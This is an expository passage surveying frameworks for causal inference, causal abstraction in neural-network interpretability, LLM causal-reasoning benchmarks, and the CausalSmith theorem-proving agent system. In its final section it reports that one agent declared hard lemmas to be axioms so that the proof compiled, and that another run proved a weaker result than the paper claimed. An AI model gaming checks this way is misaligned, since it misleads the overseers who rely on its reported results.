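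More recent work often combines the two languages. Yang and Bareinboim's 2025 paper defines potential outcomes through structural equations and uses graphs to reason about them. In their 2026 review, Wang, Richardson and Robins recommend stating the question in potential outcomes, examining the assumptions with a graph or structural equations, deriving a formula and only then choosing a statistical method. Their main illustration is a 2018 study, co-written by Wang, that defined an average effect in potential outcomes, drew both a DAG and a single-world graph (a type of graph Richardson and Robins invented), and then derived several estimators. A single study by one of the review's own authors doesn't show how many researchers work this way.

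## Whether causal inference needs more than probability, 1993–2026

Potential outcomes, structural equations and the do operator all add something to the joint distribution of the recorded variables. Pearl has argued since the early 1990s that this addition goes beyond probability theory. Others reply that ordinary conditional probability is enough, as long as the model includes the intervention as a variable.

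### Why Pearl wanted a new operator

Pearl argued in the 1994 paper on a calculus of actions that if we have a probability for every possible state of the world, Bayes's rule determines how to revise those probabilities after any observation, but not after an action. His example is a barometer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a storm on 20% of days, and that the reading is low before 90% of storms and on 10% of other days. Seeing a low reading raises the probability of a storm to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. Squeezing the barometer until it reads low should leave the probability at 0.20, but conditioning on "the reading is low" would again give 0.69.

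Pearl did not think decision theory solved the problem, because it treats an action as only a label for a probability distribution. The distributions for actions A and B do not determine the distribution for doing both, so an analyst would have to specify one for every combination in advance. Ten switches that a person can force on, force off or leave alone would require 3^10 = 59,049 distributions.

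Philosophers had proposed an alternative to conditioning called imaging. Conditioning on a low reading discards the possibilities with a high reading and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Imaging instead moves the probability of each discarded possibility to the most similar one that remains. If the most similar one has the same weather, the probability of a storm stays at 0.20, as it should. Pearl objected that imaging hardly restricts which possibilities count as similar. A causal graph does restrict them, because it shows which mechanisms the action leaves unchanged.

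Pearl thought it too much work to draw a node for every possible action, as influence diagrams do. Yet in the same paper he defined the do operator by adding an intervention node and conditioning on it, so the definition uses only ordinary conditioning. This left open which assumptions such a node requires.

### Causes relative to a decision

David Heckerman of Microsoft Research and Ross Shachter of Stanford thought Pearl was wrong to start from the concept of intervention. Heckerman had tried to unite causal modelling with decision analysis in a 1994 conference paper, *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman, 2013). He and Shachter developed the idea in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, where they criticised Pearl for taking for granted interventions that affect other variables only through the one they set. Suppose we want to know whether feeling wealthy makes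 a person happy, and we give someone a large sum of money that they know is stolen. If they don't care where money comes from, this is the right kind of intervention. For most people it isn't, because knowing about the theft also affects their happiness directly. So we need some causal knowledge to recognise such an intervention.

Their definition starts with a person who has to choose an act. The act and the unknown state of the world together determine what happens. A variable is unresponsive to the decision if, in every state the person considers possible, it has the same value whatever the person chooses. It is unresponsive "in states limited by" a set C if it can differ between two acts only when something in C also differs. The causes of a variable, with respect to a decision, are a minimal set C for which the variable is unresponsive in this second sense.

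For example, a doctor decides whether to recommend a treatment. Under each of the two possible recommendations, the patient may or may not take the treatment and may or may not be cured, which gives 16 combinations. The doctor rules out the four in which the patient would make the same choice under both recommendations but be cured under only one. In the other 12, the recommendation can affect the cure only by changing whether the patient takes the treatment. Taking the treatment is therefore a cause of the cure with respect to the recommendation.

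The same variable can be a cause with respect to one decision and not another. Someone might believe that changing an embryo's sex chromosomes at conception would change the risk of breast cancer, but that a sex-change operation at birth would not. Heckerman and Shachter say it then makes no sense to ask, without specifying a decision, whether sex causes breast cancer. Miguel Hernán later objected to talk of "the effect of obesity" for much the same reason.

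This account doesn't take causes as given, but it relies on counterfactuals, because it compares what would happen in the same state of the world under different acts. Heckerman and Shachter say that decision makers are comfortable answering such questions, but the answers may be impossible to check. For example, in the relapse trial of the previous section, the treatment counts as a cause in model B but not in model A, and no experiment can distinguish the two models. Heckerman and Shachter accept that an ordinary influence diagram, which uses only probabilities, is adequate for making the decision itself.

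### Regimes

Philip Dawid wanted an account of causal inference that did not need counterfactuals. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), he suggests that "assisted decision making" would be a better name for most causal inference. In his example, a person with a headache wonders whether to take aspirin. To decide, they need two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one for each choice. Records of other people's headaches can supply these only if something connects the records with the decision.

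Dawid makes the connection with a regime indicator, F. It is 1 if someone administers the treatment, 0 if someone withholds it, and ∅ if people are left to their own choices. It resembles Pearl's intervention node, except that F has no probability distribution. If T is the treatment a person actually gets and Y is the outcome, the simplest assumption is

Y ⊥⊥ F | T.

This means that, among people who take aspirin, headaches last equally long on average whether the people chose the aspirin or someone gave it to them. That is often false, because people with worse headaches are more likely to take something. If Z is the severity of the headache, a more plausible pair of assumptions is Z ⊥⊥ F and Y ⊥⊥ F | {T, Z}. If people at every level of severity sometimes choose treatment t, then

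P(y | F = t) = sum over z of P(y | z, F = t) P(z | F = t)

= sum over z of P(y | T = t, z, F = t) P(z | F = t)

= sum over z of P(y | T = t, z, F = ∅) P(z | F = ∅).

The second line holds because everyone gets treatment t in that regime, and the third uses the two assumptions. The result is the back-door adjustment formula, derived without the do-operator.

Because the regime indicator F is not random, the usual definition of independence does not apply to it. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) gives a definition that does and shows when familiar rules such as symmetry still hold. Some of Dawid's proofs go beyond this framework by treating different regime indicators as independent of each other, but Richardson and Robins found that his conclusions are still correct.

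Dawid is stricter than Pearl about what a graph means. In his graphs, an arrow has no meaning beyond the independences that d-separation finds, including those that involve F. In *Beware of the DAG!*, Dawid (2010) warned that DAGs appear to justify causal conclusions from independences in purely observational data, and asked researchers to separate formal causal language from their intuitive causal assumptions.

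In the sprinkler network, for example, three Markov equivalent graphs fit the sixteen probabilities but do not all predict the same effect of turning on the sprinkler. If we add F, with an arrow into Sprinkler, the two graphs with Season → Sprinkler are still equivalent to each other, and in both, turning on the sprinkler leaves the probability of rain at 0.35. The graph with Sprinkler → Season, which gives 0.20, is no longer equivalent to them because it lacks the collider F → Sprinkler ← Season. The causal claim that the sprinkler does not affect the season is now expressed as an independence, Season ⊥⊥ F.

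This graph does not predict the effect of seeding the clouds, because it has no regime indicator for rain. An ordinary causal Bayesian network predicts the effect of intervening on any variable. Dawid's approach therefore suits someone who has a single decision to make and does not need to defend the other arrows as causal. It is less suited to Pearl's problem of predicting the effects of actions that nobody anticipated.

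Dawid remarks that Pearl pioneered intervention variables in 1993 and then largely abandoned them, for reasons Dawid finds obscure. Pearl replied in a 2022 editorial, *Causation and decision*, where he described Dawid's framework as compatible in many respects with causal graphs.

### The same parameters in two systems

Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, describe a procedure for turning a causal graph and an intervention into an ordinary Bayesian network:

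1. Draw the graph for the recorded cases, and give each variable's table its own unknown parameters.
2. Draw a second copy for a new case in which someone sets the treatment, and leave out the arrows into the treatment.
3. Connect the parameters to both copies, except those for the treatment's table.

The analyst then uses Bayes's rule to infer the parameters from the records and predict the new case from the parameters. In a twin network, by contrast, the two copies describe the same person and share that person's hidden traits.

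Lattimore and Rohde test the method on invented records of 850 patients. The table gives the number with a good outcome:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 50 of 200 (25%) | 180 of 360 (50%) |
| Z = 1 | 200 of 250 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| All patients | 250 of 450 (56%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |

Treatment 1 does better in both groups defined by Z but worse overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. If Z affects both the treatment and the outcome, as disease severity might, we should adjust for it. The estimated rate of good outcomes is then 43.8% if everyone received treatment 0 and 63.6% if everyone received treatment 1. If the treatment affects Z, which might be blood pressure, we should use the overall rates, which slightly favor treatment 0.

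With uniform priors, the Bayesian calculation agrees closely with surgery both when Z is a common cause, where it gives 43.9% and 63.0%, and when Z is an effect. The small differences come from the priors and shrink as the number of patients grows. But the modeller has to choose between the two graphs beforehand, because the records are identical in both cases.

### The aspirin model

Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, make the most general claim. They argue that probabilistic modelling can answer any causal question without special notation, though they do not deny that the notation is useful. Their main example also concerns aspirin. Let Z be the severity of a headache, T the dose a person takes and Y how long the headache lasts. On a logarithmic scale, the model is

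log T = a log Z + noise,

log Y = b log Z − c log T + noise.

People with worse headaches take more aspirin and have longer headaches, so a and b are positive. The coefficient c measures how well aspirin works. Mlodozeniec and colleagues simulate data with a = 1.5, b = 2.68 and c = 1, and with standard deviations of 0.15 for log Z and 0.07 for the noise in log T. In the simulated records, the slope of log Y on log T is

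−c + ab × 0.15² / (a² × 0.15² + 0.07²) = −1 + 1.63 = 0.63.

(Their printed formula for the average duration at each dose is wrong, but their joint distribution gives this slope.) People who take twice as much aspirin therefore have headaches that last about 55% longer, even though aspirin shortens headaches.

To find out what would happen if someone assigned the dose, they write one joint distribution for the records and a new, intervened-on case. If θ stands for all the unknown parameters and an asterisk marks the new case, it is

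p(θ) × [product over i of p(zi | θ) p(ti | zi, θ) p(yi | ti, zi, θ)] × p(z* | θ) q(t*) p(y* | t*, z*, θ).

The bracket covers the people in the records. The factors after it describe the new case, in which q(t*) gives the assigned dose a probability of 1 whatever the severity. The distributions for severity and duration are the same in both parts, so the records provide information about the new case. Given the parameters, the average duration is proportional to (t*)^−c. With c = 1, doubling the assigned dose halves the average duration.

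In this view, surgery is a rule for building the second part of the joint distribution from the first, and do(t) is shorthand for the result. Mlodozeniec and colleagues quote with approval Taco Cohen's joking definition of a causal Bayesian network as a Bayesian network "with the word 'causal' prepended". They also say that the three rules of the do-calculus follow from probability theory and the definition of an intervention, so anyone could derive the same results without the rules. This is correct, and Pearl proved the rules from the same premises.

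They are less convincing about equivalent graphs. The aspirin graph has an arrow between every two variables, so all six possible orderings are Markov equivalent, and surgery on different ones gives different effects. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call this a "complete non-issue" for a joint model, because the modeller has to state how the two parts are related. But the modeller still has to choose that relation. Someone could factorise the records as p(t) p(z | t) p(y | t, z), which fits them equally well, and assume that the last two factors stay the same in the new case. Assigning twice the dose would then make headaches more severe and about 55% longer, instead of half as long.

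Probability theory does not rule out this second model. We reject it because we know that taking a pill does not change how bad the headache was beforehand. A joint model makes the mistake easier to see, because its author has to write down that severity would still depend on dose in the same way if someone assigned the dose. For exercise and sleep, where either might affect the other, writing the assumption down would not show which version is right.

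### One assumption in four notations

Each approach needs to assume that some mechanisms stay the same when someone intervenes. For the aspirin example, the assumptions are:

| Approach | Severity | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | do(t) leaves P(z) unchanged | do(t) leaves P(y given t, z) unchanged |
| Heckerman and Shachter | unresponsive to the decision | unresponsive to the decision in states limited by dose |
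| Dawid | Z ⊥⊥ F | Y ⊥⊥ F given {T, Z} |
| Lattimore and Rohde; Mlodozeniec and colleagues | same parameters in both parts | same parameters in both parts |

Heckerman and Shachter's version is the strongest, since it concerns every possible state of the world and not just probabilities. Records of people who chose their own doses cannot establish any of the four versions of the assumption, because they come from only one regime. A trial that assigned doses at random would provide data from another regime and could show that the assumption was false.

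Counterfactual questions also require choosing what the actual and imagined cases share. Mlodozeniec and colleagues imagine a friend with a headache and ask how long it would have lasted with more aspirin. Suppose the headache lasted four hours and the imagined dose is twice the actual one. If both cases share the severity and the noise in the equation for duration, the answer is exactly two hours. But if the noise comes from small differences between tablets, a different dose would have come with different noise, and the answer is a range of durations.

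Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that structural models can be too restrictive because they keep every disturbance the same. The criticism is fair for the usual practice, but a structural model could give each tablet its own disturbance and reach the same answer. They also show that two equations for duration can fit the same records but imply different counterfactuals. Writing down a joint distribution does not remove this difficulty, which also arose in the relapse trial.

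### When the data cannot settle the answer

If a hidden variable makes an effect unidentifiable, the do-calculus gives no formula for it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that Bayesian inference does not require identifiability, so a Bayesian can still calculate an answer. But that answer depends on the prior, even with unlimited data.

In our earlier example of the bow pattern, where a hidden U affects both X and Y, the probability that Y = 1 after someone sets X to 1 was 0.45 + 0.5q, where q is the probability that Y is 1 when X is 1 and U is 0. That combination never occurs in the records. Suppose a Bayesian starts with uniform, independent priors for q and the other unknown probabilities. Their estimate of the probability that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 starts at 0.50, moves to 0.70 as the records come in and stays there. The 95% range settles at 0.46 to 0.94, and more records would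 not narrow it. If the prior for q averaged 0.9 instead, the estimate would end up at 0.90, and if it averaged 0.1, the estimate would end up at 0.50.

Lattimore and Rohde describe the same problem in general terms. The data determine one set of parameters, the effect depends on another, and only the prior connects the two. They add that the data may have no value for the causal question. This is too pessimistic for yes-or-no variables, since the records in our example rule out any effect below 0.45 or above 0.95. In a shorter paper, *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (Lattimore and Rohde, 2019), they say instead that the data may still give useful bounds on the effect.

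The do-calculus has a clear advantage here because the ID algorithm can establish from the graph, before anyone collects data, that the effect is not identifiable. The Bayesian calculation produces 0.70 without warning of this, so the user has to discover the problem by trying other priors or noticing that the range has stopped shrinking.

The do-calculus also helps when the effect is identifiable but a hidden variable is complicated. In the smoking example, a full joint model needs priors for the frequency of every possible genotype and its associated cancer risk. Lattimore and Rohde avoided these priors by rearranging the probabilities until the hidden variable disappeared, and called the resulting expression "distinctly Pearlian". The do-calculus had already shown that the front-door formula existed. Lattimore and Rohde knew of no systematic and practical way to find such rearrangements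 within the Bayesian approach, and suggested adapting the ID algorithm.

A joint model has its own advantages. It accounts for the uncertainty from small samples, which an identification formula leaves to a later step. It can use the belief that two variables are nearly independent, whereas a missing arrow means they are exactly independent. It can also represent systems that do not fit a fixed graph. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a casino game in which a player rolls a die and draws that many cards, so the number of variables depends on the roll. A program that makes random choices can represent this easily, and we can still ask whether the player would have won had they rolled a six.

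A joint model can even estimate a probability that the three rules of the do-calculus cannot derive, such as the probability that both twins cough in the example of the three surveys. A Bayesian who fitted the graph to all three surveys should approach the right answer as the surveys grew, because every set of tables that fits the surveys gives the same probability.

### What counts as statistics

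Mlodozeniec and colleagues think the dispute is mostly about words. Pearl has said that nobody can answer causal questions "without snapping out of statistical vocabulary", while the statistician Andrew Gelman found it "baffling" that Pearl and others keep adding causal structure to statistical problems. Pearl uses "statistical" to mean whatever one can work out from the distribution of the observed variables. Gelman uses the word more broadly, but agrees that solving causal problems requires substantive assumptions as well as data.

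Pearl is right in his narrow sense of the word, and the aspirin model illustrates why, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues are right that statistics in the broader sense can deal with interventions. They quote machine-learning papers that repeat Pearl's claim without explaining the narrow meaning, and worry that newcomers will conclude that probability cannot express causal questions at all. They also note that statisticians have long studied what happens when a distribution changes, for instance when they apply a model to people who differ from those in the original data.

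Pearl later distinguished associational from causal concepts, using "causal" for anything that the observed distribution does not define. Mlodozeniec and colleagues find this clearer but too broad. By this definition, how well a diagnostic test developed in one hospital will work in another would be a causal question, even if nobody intervenes on anything. Pearl might well accept that, since he has used causal graphs to apply the results of a trial in Los Angeles to New York.

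## Interventions on neural networks and causal reasoning by AI models, 2021–2026

A trained neural network is unusually easy to intervene on. It passes numbers through layers of units called neurons, each of which typically computes a weighted sum of values from the layer before and applies a simple function to the result. Anyone with a copy of the program has every arrow and weight, and therefore knows all the structural equations. They can also record any internal value, so no common cause is hidden, and they can overwrite any value, which is graph surgery on the system itself.

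In a neural network, researchers can measure the equivalent of quantities that no experiment on people could measure, such as the mood someone would have if they exercised but slept as they would have without exercise. They run the network on two inputs and put an intermediate value from one run into the other. According to Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), Jesse Vig and colleagues used this kind of mediation analysis in 2020 to trace gender bias through the layers of a language model.

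But knowing billions of equations does not tell us how a network adds numbers or chooses a pronoun. We would like a much smaller causal model, with variables people understand, that describes what the network does. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a theory of when such a model is correct. (Atticus Geiger should not be confused with Dan Geiger, who worked on d-separation.)

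### Copying a value from one run to another

Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and we suspect that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. It has two neurons between input and output:

h1 = a + b, h2 = c, output = h1 + h2.

To test our guess without relying on the equations, we can use an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
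2. Run it on a source input, say (4, 5, 8), and record that h1 is 9.
3. Run the base input again, but set h1 to 9.
4. Make the same change in the proposed algorithm. With S = 9 and c = 3, it gives 12.

The network also gives 12, as predicted. If we had thought that h1 held b + c, we would have predicted 1 + 13 = 14 and been wrong. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the prediction.

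The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree in this way under every intervention that has a counterpart in both. Let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and let ω translate interventions. Then we require

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω translates. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm also has its own group of neurons, and we ignore any neurons left over. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, the equation alone would not tell us where in the network each variable is.

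### Variables spread over several neurons

Trained networks are seldom this tidy. Here is another network that adds three numbers:

h1 = a + b + 2c, h2 = a + b − 2c, output = 0.75h1 + 0.25h2.

The base input now gives h1 = 9 and h2 = −3, and the source input gives h1 = 25 and h2 = −7. Copying only h1 from the source to the base changes the output to 18, and copying only h2 changes it to 5. Neither matches the 12 that the algorithm predicts.

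However, the average of the two neurons is a + b. If we copy the average from the source (9) and keep the difference from the base (12), the neurons become 15 and 3, and the output is 12. This works for every pair of inputs. Geometrically, we have rotated the axes by 45 degrees and copied one of the new coordinates. Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by training.

This intervention sets h1 to 9 plus half of whatever the difference would otherwise have been, so the neuron's new function depends on the old ones. Neither neuron is set to a constant, and earlier theories of abstraction did not cover such interventions. In the current version of their theory, Geiger and colleagues allow any operation that turns old functions into new ones, which they call an interventional. They then pick out sets of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions, in that the order does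 not matter for different variables and a later intervention on the same variable replaces an earlier one. Such a set is equivalent to ordinary interventions on new variables, in this case the average and the difference.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Two squares and two circles show the same relation, as do two mismatched pairs, but a matched pair and a mismatched pair do not. The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two answers. Researchers could not find groups of neurons that corresponded to this algorithm's variables, but they found the variables after rotating a layer.

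### Maps that fit any algorithm

If we may rotate the neurons' values, it is not obvious why we should stop there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
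- Different inputs always produce different values in each layer.
- Some setting of each layer produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

A map can make a network appear to implement an algorithm that it does not implement. Since each layer still distinguishes all the inputs, the map can label each of the layer's states with the original input and the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input. Copying that value from another run usually creates a combination of labels that never occurs normally. The map can assign this combination to any state, including one that produces the output the algorithm predicts.

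The researchers also trained flexible maps for the task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records which of the two people is giving. With a nonlinear map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, so the map must have supplied the algorithm. With linear maps, the accuracy for a model with 410 million parameters rose during the model's training, roughly as it learned the task.

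The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. One map failed when they tested it on names absent from its training data. Testing every proposed abstraction on new kinds of input may therefore be one safeguard.

Another response is to restrict the maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat any claim that a network implements an algorithm as relative to a class of permitted maps. Much of the research on language models permits only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear one, although other researchers had found nonlinear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences. Restricting the maps is a reasonable answer to the theorem, but it makes the test's result depend on an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues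 also recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the assumption holds, and say that otherwise they know of no principled way to choose.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead. Suppose we add a third neuron, h3 = a, to our second network and give it no outgoing connections, so the network's outputs stay the same. The three neurons together now determine a, b and c, so a reversible linear map can extract b + c. If we copy b + c = 13 from the source and keep a = 1 and c = 3 from the base, the neurons become 17, 5 and 1, and the output is 14. An algorithm that starts by adding b and c would give the same output, and the match holds for every pair of inputs, even though the map gets part of its information from a neuron that affects nothing.

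In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a similar thought experiment and then find the same problem in real language models. They looked for a variable that makes the verb plural when the subject is a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Competent speakers don't follow this rule, and the model, Pythia-1b, didn't either. They still found a map under which copying the subject's gender from one sentence to another changed the verb's number. The map linked a direction that distinguishes men from women to an unrelated direction that controls the verb.

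They call this a parasite feature and prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

The researchers' second case is more plausible than the rule about women and plural verbs, which is easy to dismiss. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If a model represents the carry as a variable, copying its value from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates succeeded. The researchers then removed those coordinates from the layer. The model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before, so it hardly seems to need them for addition.

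The researchers acknowledge that networks can compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof. Their definition also requires the two directions to be causally independent, a condition they leave partly informal. The condition is clearly met for gender and verb number but is harder to judge for the carry. Still, high interchange intervention accuracy alone is not enough to show that a network uses a variable.

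### What adaptation reveals

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps its regret low under a large enough set of changes to that environment. Regret is the difference between the agent's performance and the best possible performance. For an optimal agent, the model is exact. Researchers already knew the converse, that an agent with a causal model can adapt to such changes.

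The barometer from the previous section shows how behaviour can reveal a causal model. A sailor loses 1 by staying in port and 2 by sailing into a storm, so staying is best when the probability of a storm is above one half. After an ordinary low reading, the probability of a storm is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, and the sailor stays. If we tell the sailor that someone forced the reading low, a good sailor goes to sea, because the probability of a storm is only 0.20. This choice shows that the sailor does not think low readings cause storms.

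We can learn about the numbers as well. Suppose someone forces the reading low on a fraction r of days, chosen at random, and the sailor knows r but not which days. Then

P(storm | low) = (0.18 + 0.02r) / (0.26 + 0.74r),

which equals one half when r is 1/7. An optimal sailor will change plans at exactly that point. An observer who sees where the change happens learns an equation that the sailor's probabilities must satisfy, and other kinds of interference supply more equations. A sailor who is only nearly optimal may switch a little early or late, so the recovered probabilities are approximate.

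The theorem needs conditions that this example meets. The best decision must depend on the environment. If storms were so bad that the sailor never left port, we would learn nothing. The decision also must not affect the other variables that determine the payoff, and sailing does not affect the weather. The set of changes must be large, and few real agents have faced such a large set.

A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), considers an agent that can pursue many different goals in a single environment. The agent observes everything relevant about the current state, and its actions affect what happens next. If it achieves a large set of simple goals with bounded regret, an observer can work out from its policy how the environment responds to its actions. Agents that perform better or achieve more complex goals must have more accurate models. However, such a model does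 not necessarily show which parts of the environment affect which others.

Both theorems show that an observer could extract a model from what the agent would do. They don't show that a particular part of the agent stores the model. Showing that would require interventions like those on the networks above. The term "world model" doesn't imply that such a part exists, either. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly.

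### Testing language models on identification

In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues published CLadder, a benchmark of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three layers of Pearl's hierarchy. Guessing would get half of the questions right. GPT-4 answered about 62% correctly, or about 70% when it first wrote out the causal graph and the formal question.

We can infer little about current models from such scores, and questions of this kind have become a less useful test. Given the graph, software can find a valid formula or show that none exists, and a language model that can run code can use that software. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) makes this point about its own experiment, in which language models proposed sets of variables that satisfy the back-door criterion. The paper used the task to study how to choose among a model's answers.

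A common method is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. This can fail when several answers are correct. To find the effect of the sprinkler on the pavement, we can adjust for the season, the rain or both. Suppose that a model gives each of these three answers twice in ten attempts, answers three times that no adjustment is needed, and gives another wrong answer once. Six of the ten answers are correct, but the most frequent answer is wrong. In the experiment, the answers of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters varied so much that no set was clearly the most frequent. Checking each proposed set against the criterion avoids the problem.

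However, the check itself must be correct. The grader released with one benchmark did not enforce the rule against adjusting for descendants of the treatment, so the researchers used a stricter grader.

A harder test starts from a real study and provides no graph. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 questions about 139 datasets, taken from 73 published papers and three textbooks. A system must state its strategy for identifying the effect, name the treatment, outcome and control variables, and estimate the effect with a standard error. The benchmark scores the strategy and the estimate separately. Many earlier benchmarks scored only the final number, so they could not distinguish a bad research design from a mistake in carrying out a good one.

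### Machine-checked theorems from CausalSmith

By mid-2026, AI systems were also proving new theorems about causal inference. *Causal Smith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that chooses a topic, proposes and proves a theorem, and writes a paper. The proof assistant Lean checks the proofs. In the reported runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later GPT-5.6 Sol did the main mathematics, while versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus handled planning and code review.

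The agents build on Causalean, a library of 8,179 definitions and theorems that AI agents drafted under human direction. It includes the test for Markov equivalence, the second rule of the do-calculus, back-door and front-door adjustment, and a proof that the formulas from the ID algorithm are correct.

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but the theorem may not be the one the agents set out to prove. In one run, an agent declared the difficult lemmas to be axioms, and the code compiled. In another, an assumption had changed, so the code proved a weaker result than the paper claimed. CausalSmith therefore searches for unproved steps automatically and has other agents compare each formal statement with its English version. Tan and Syrgkanis do not estimate how often this comparison goes wrong.

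Of 144 runs, the system accepted 14, downgraded 59 as sound but not new enough, and rejected 71. All 14 successes filled a specific gap in existing work, such as a missing bound or rate of convergence:

| Type of question | Runs | Accepted | Downgraded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap | 44 | 14 | 22 | 8 |
| Relaxing an assumption | 51 | 0 | 29 | 22 |
| New setting | 34 | 0 | 6 | 28 |
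| Comparing methods | 15 | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Tan and Syrgkanis consider the strongest result to be one about back-door adjustment with limited data. Suppose we adjust for a confounder with d possible values in a sample of n people. Zhenghao Zeng and colleagues had shown that, in the worst case, the mean squared error of any estimate of the average effect is at least of the order of

1/n + (d / (n log n))².

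The estimators they studied missed this bound by a factor of about log² n. CausalSmith found one that reaches it, provided that at least a fixed share of the people at each value of the confounder are treated and at least a fixed share are untreated. The estimator uses part of the sample to identify common values. It compares treated and untreated people directly for these values and uses a polynomial approximation for rare ones. The Lean proof assumes the lower bound, which comes from Zeng and colleagues.

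Together, the two bounds imply that the worst-case error can shrink to zero only if d grows more slowly than n log n. In our earlier example, adjusting for twenty yes-or-no variables gave more than a million combinations. With 10,000 patients, n log n is about 92,000, so no estimator is likely to do well in the worst case without further assumptions.

CausalSmith did much worse on identification and structural models than on statistics. Only one of its 94 runs in these two areas succeeded. Another 34 failed because the system judged their mathematics sound but not new enough. When a run relaxed an assumption, for example, the reviewing agents often judged the result correct but routine. The system's own agents made these judgements of novelty, and no human experts have checked them independently.
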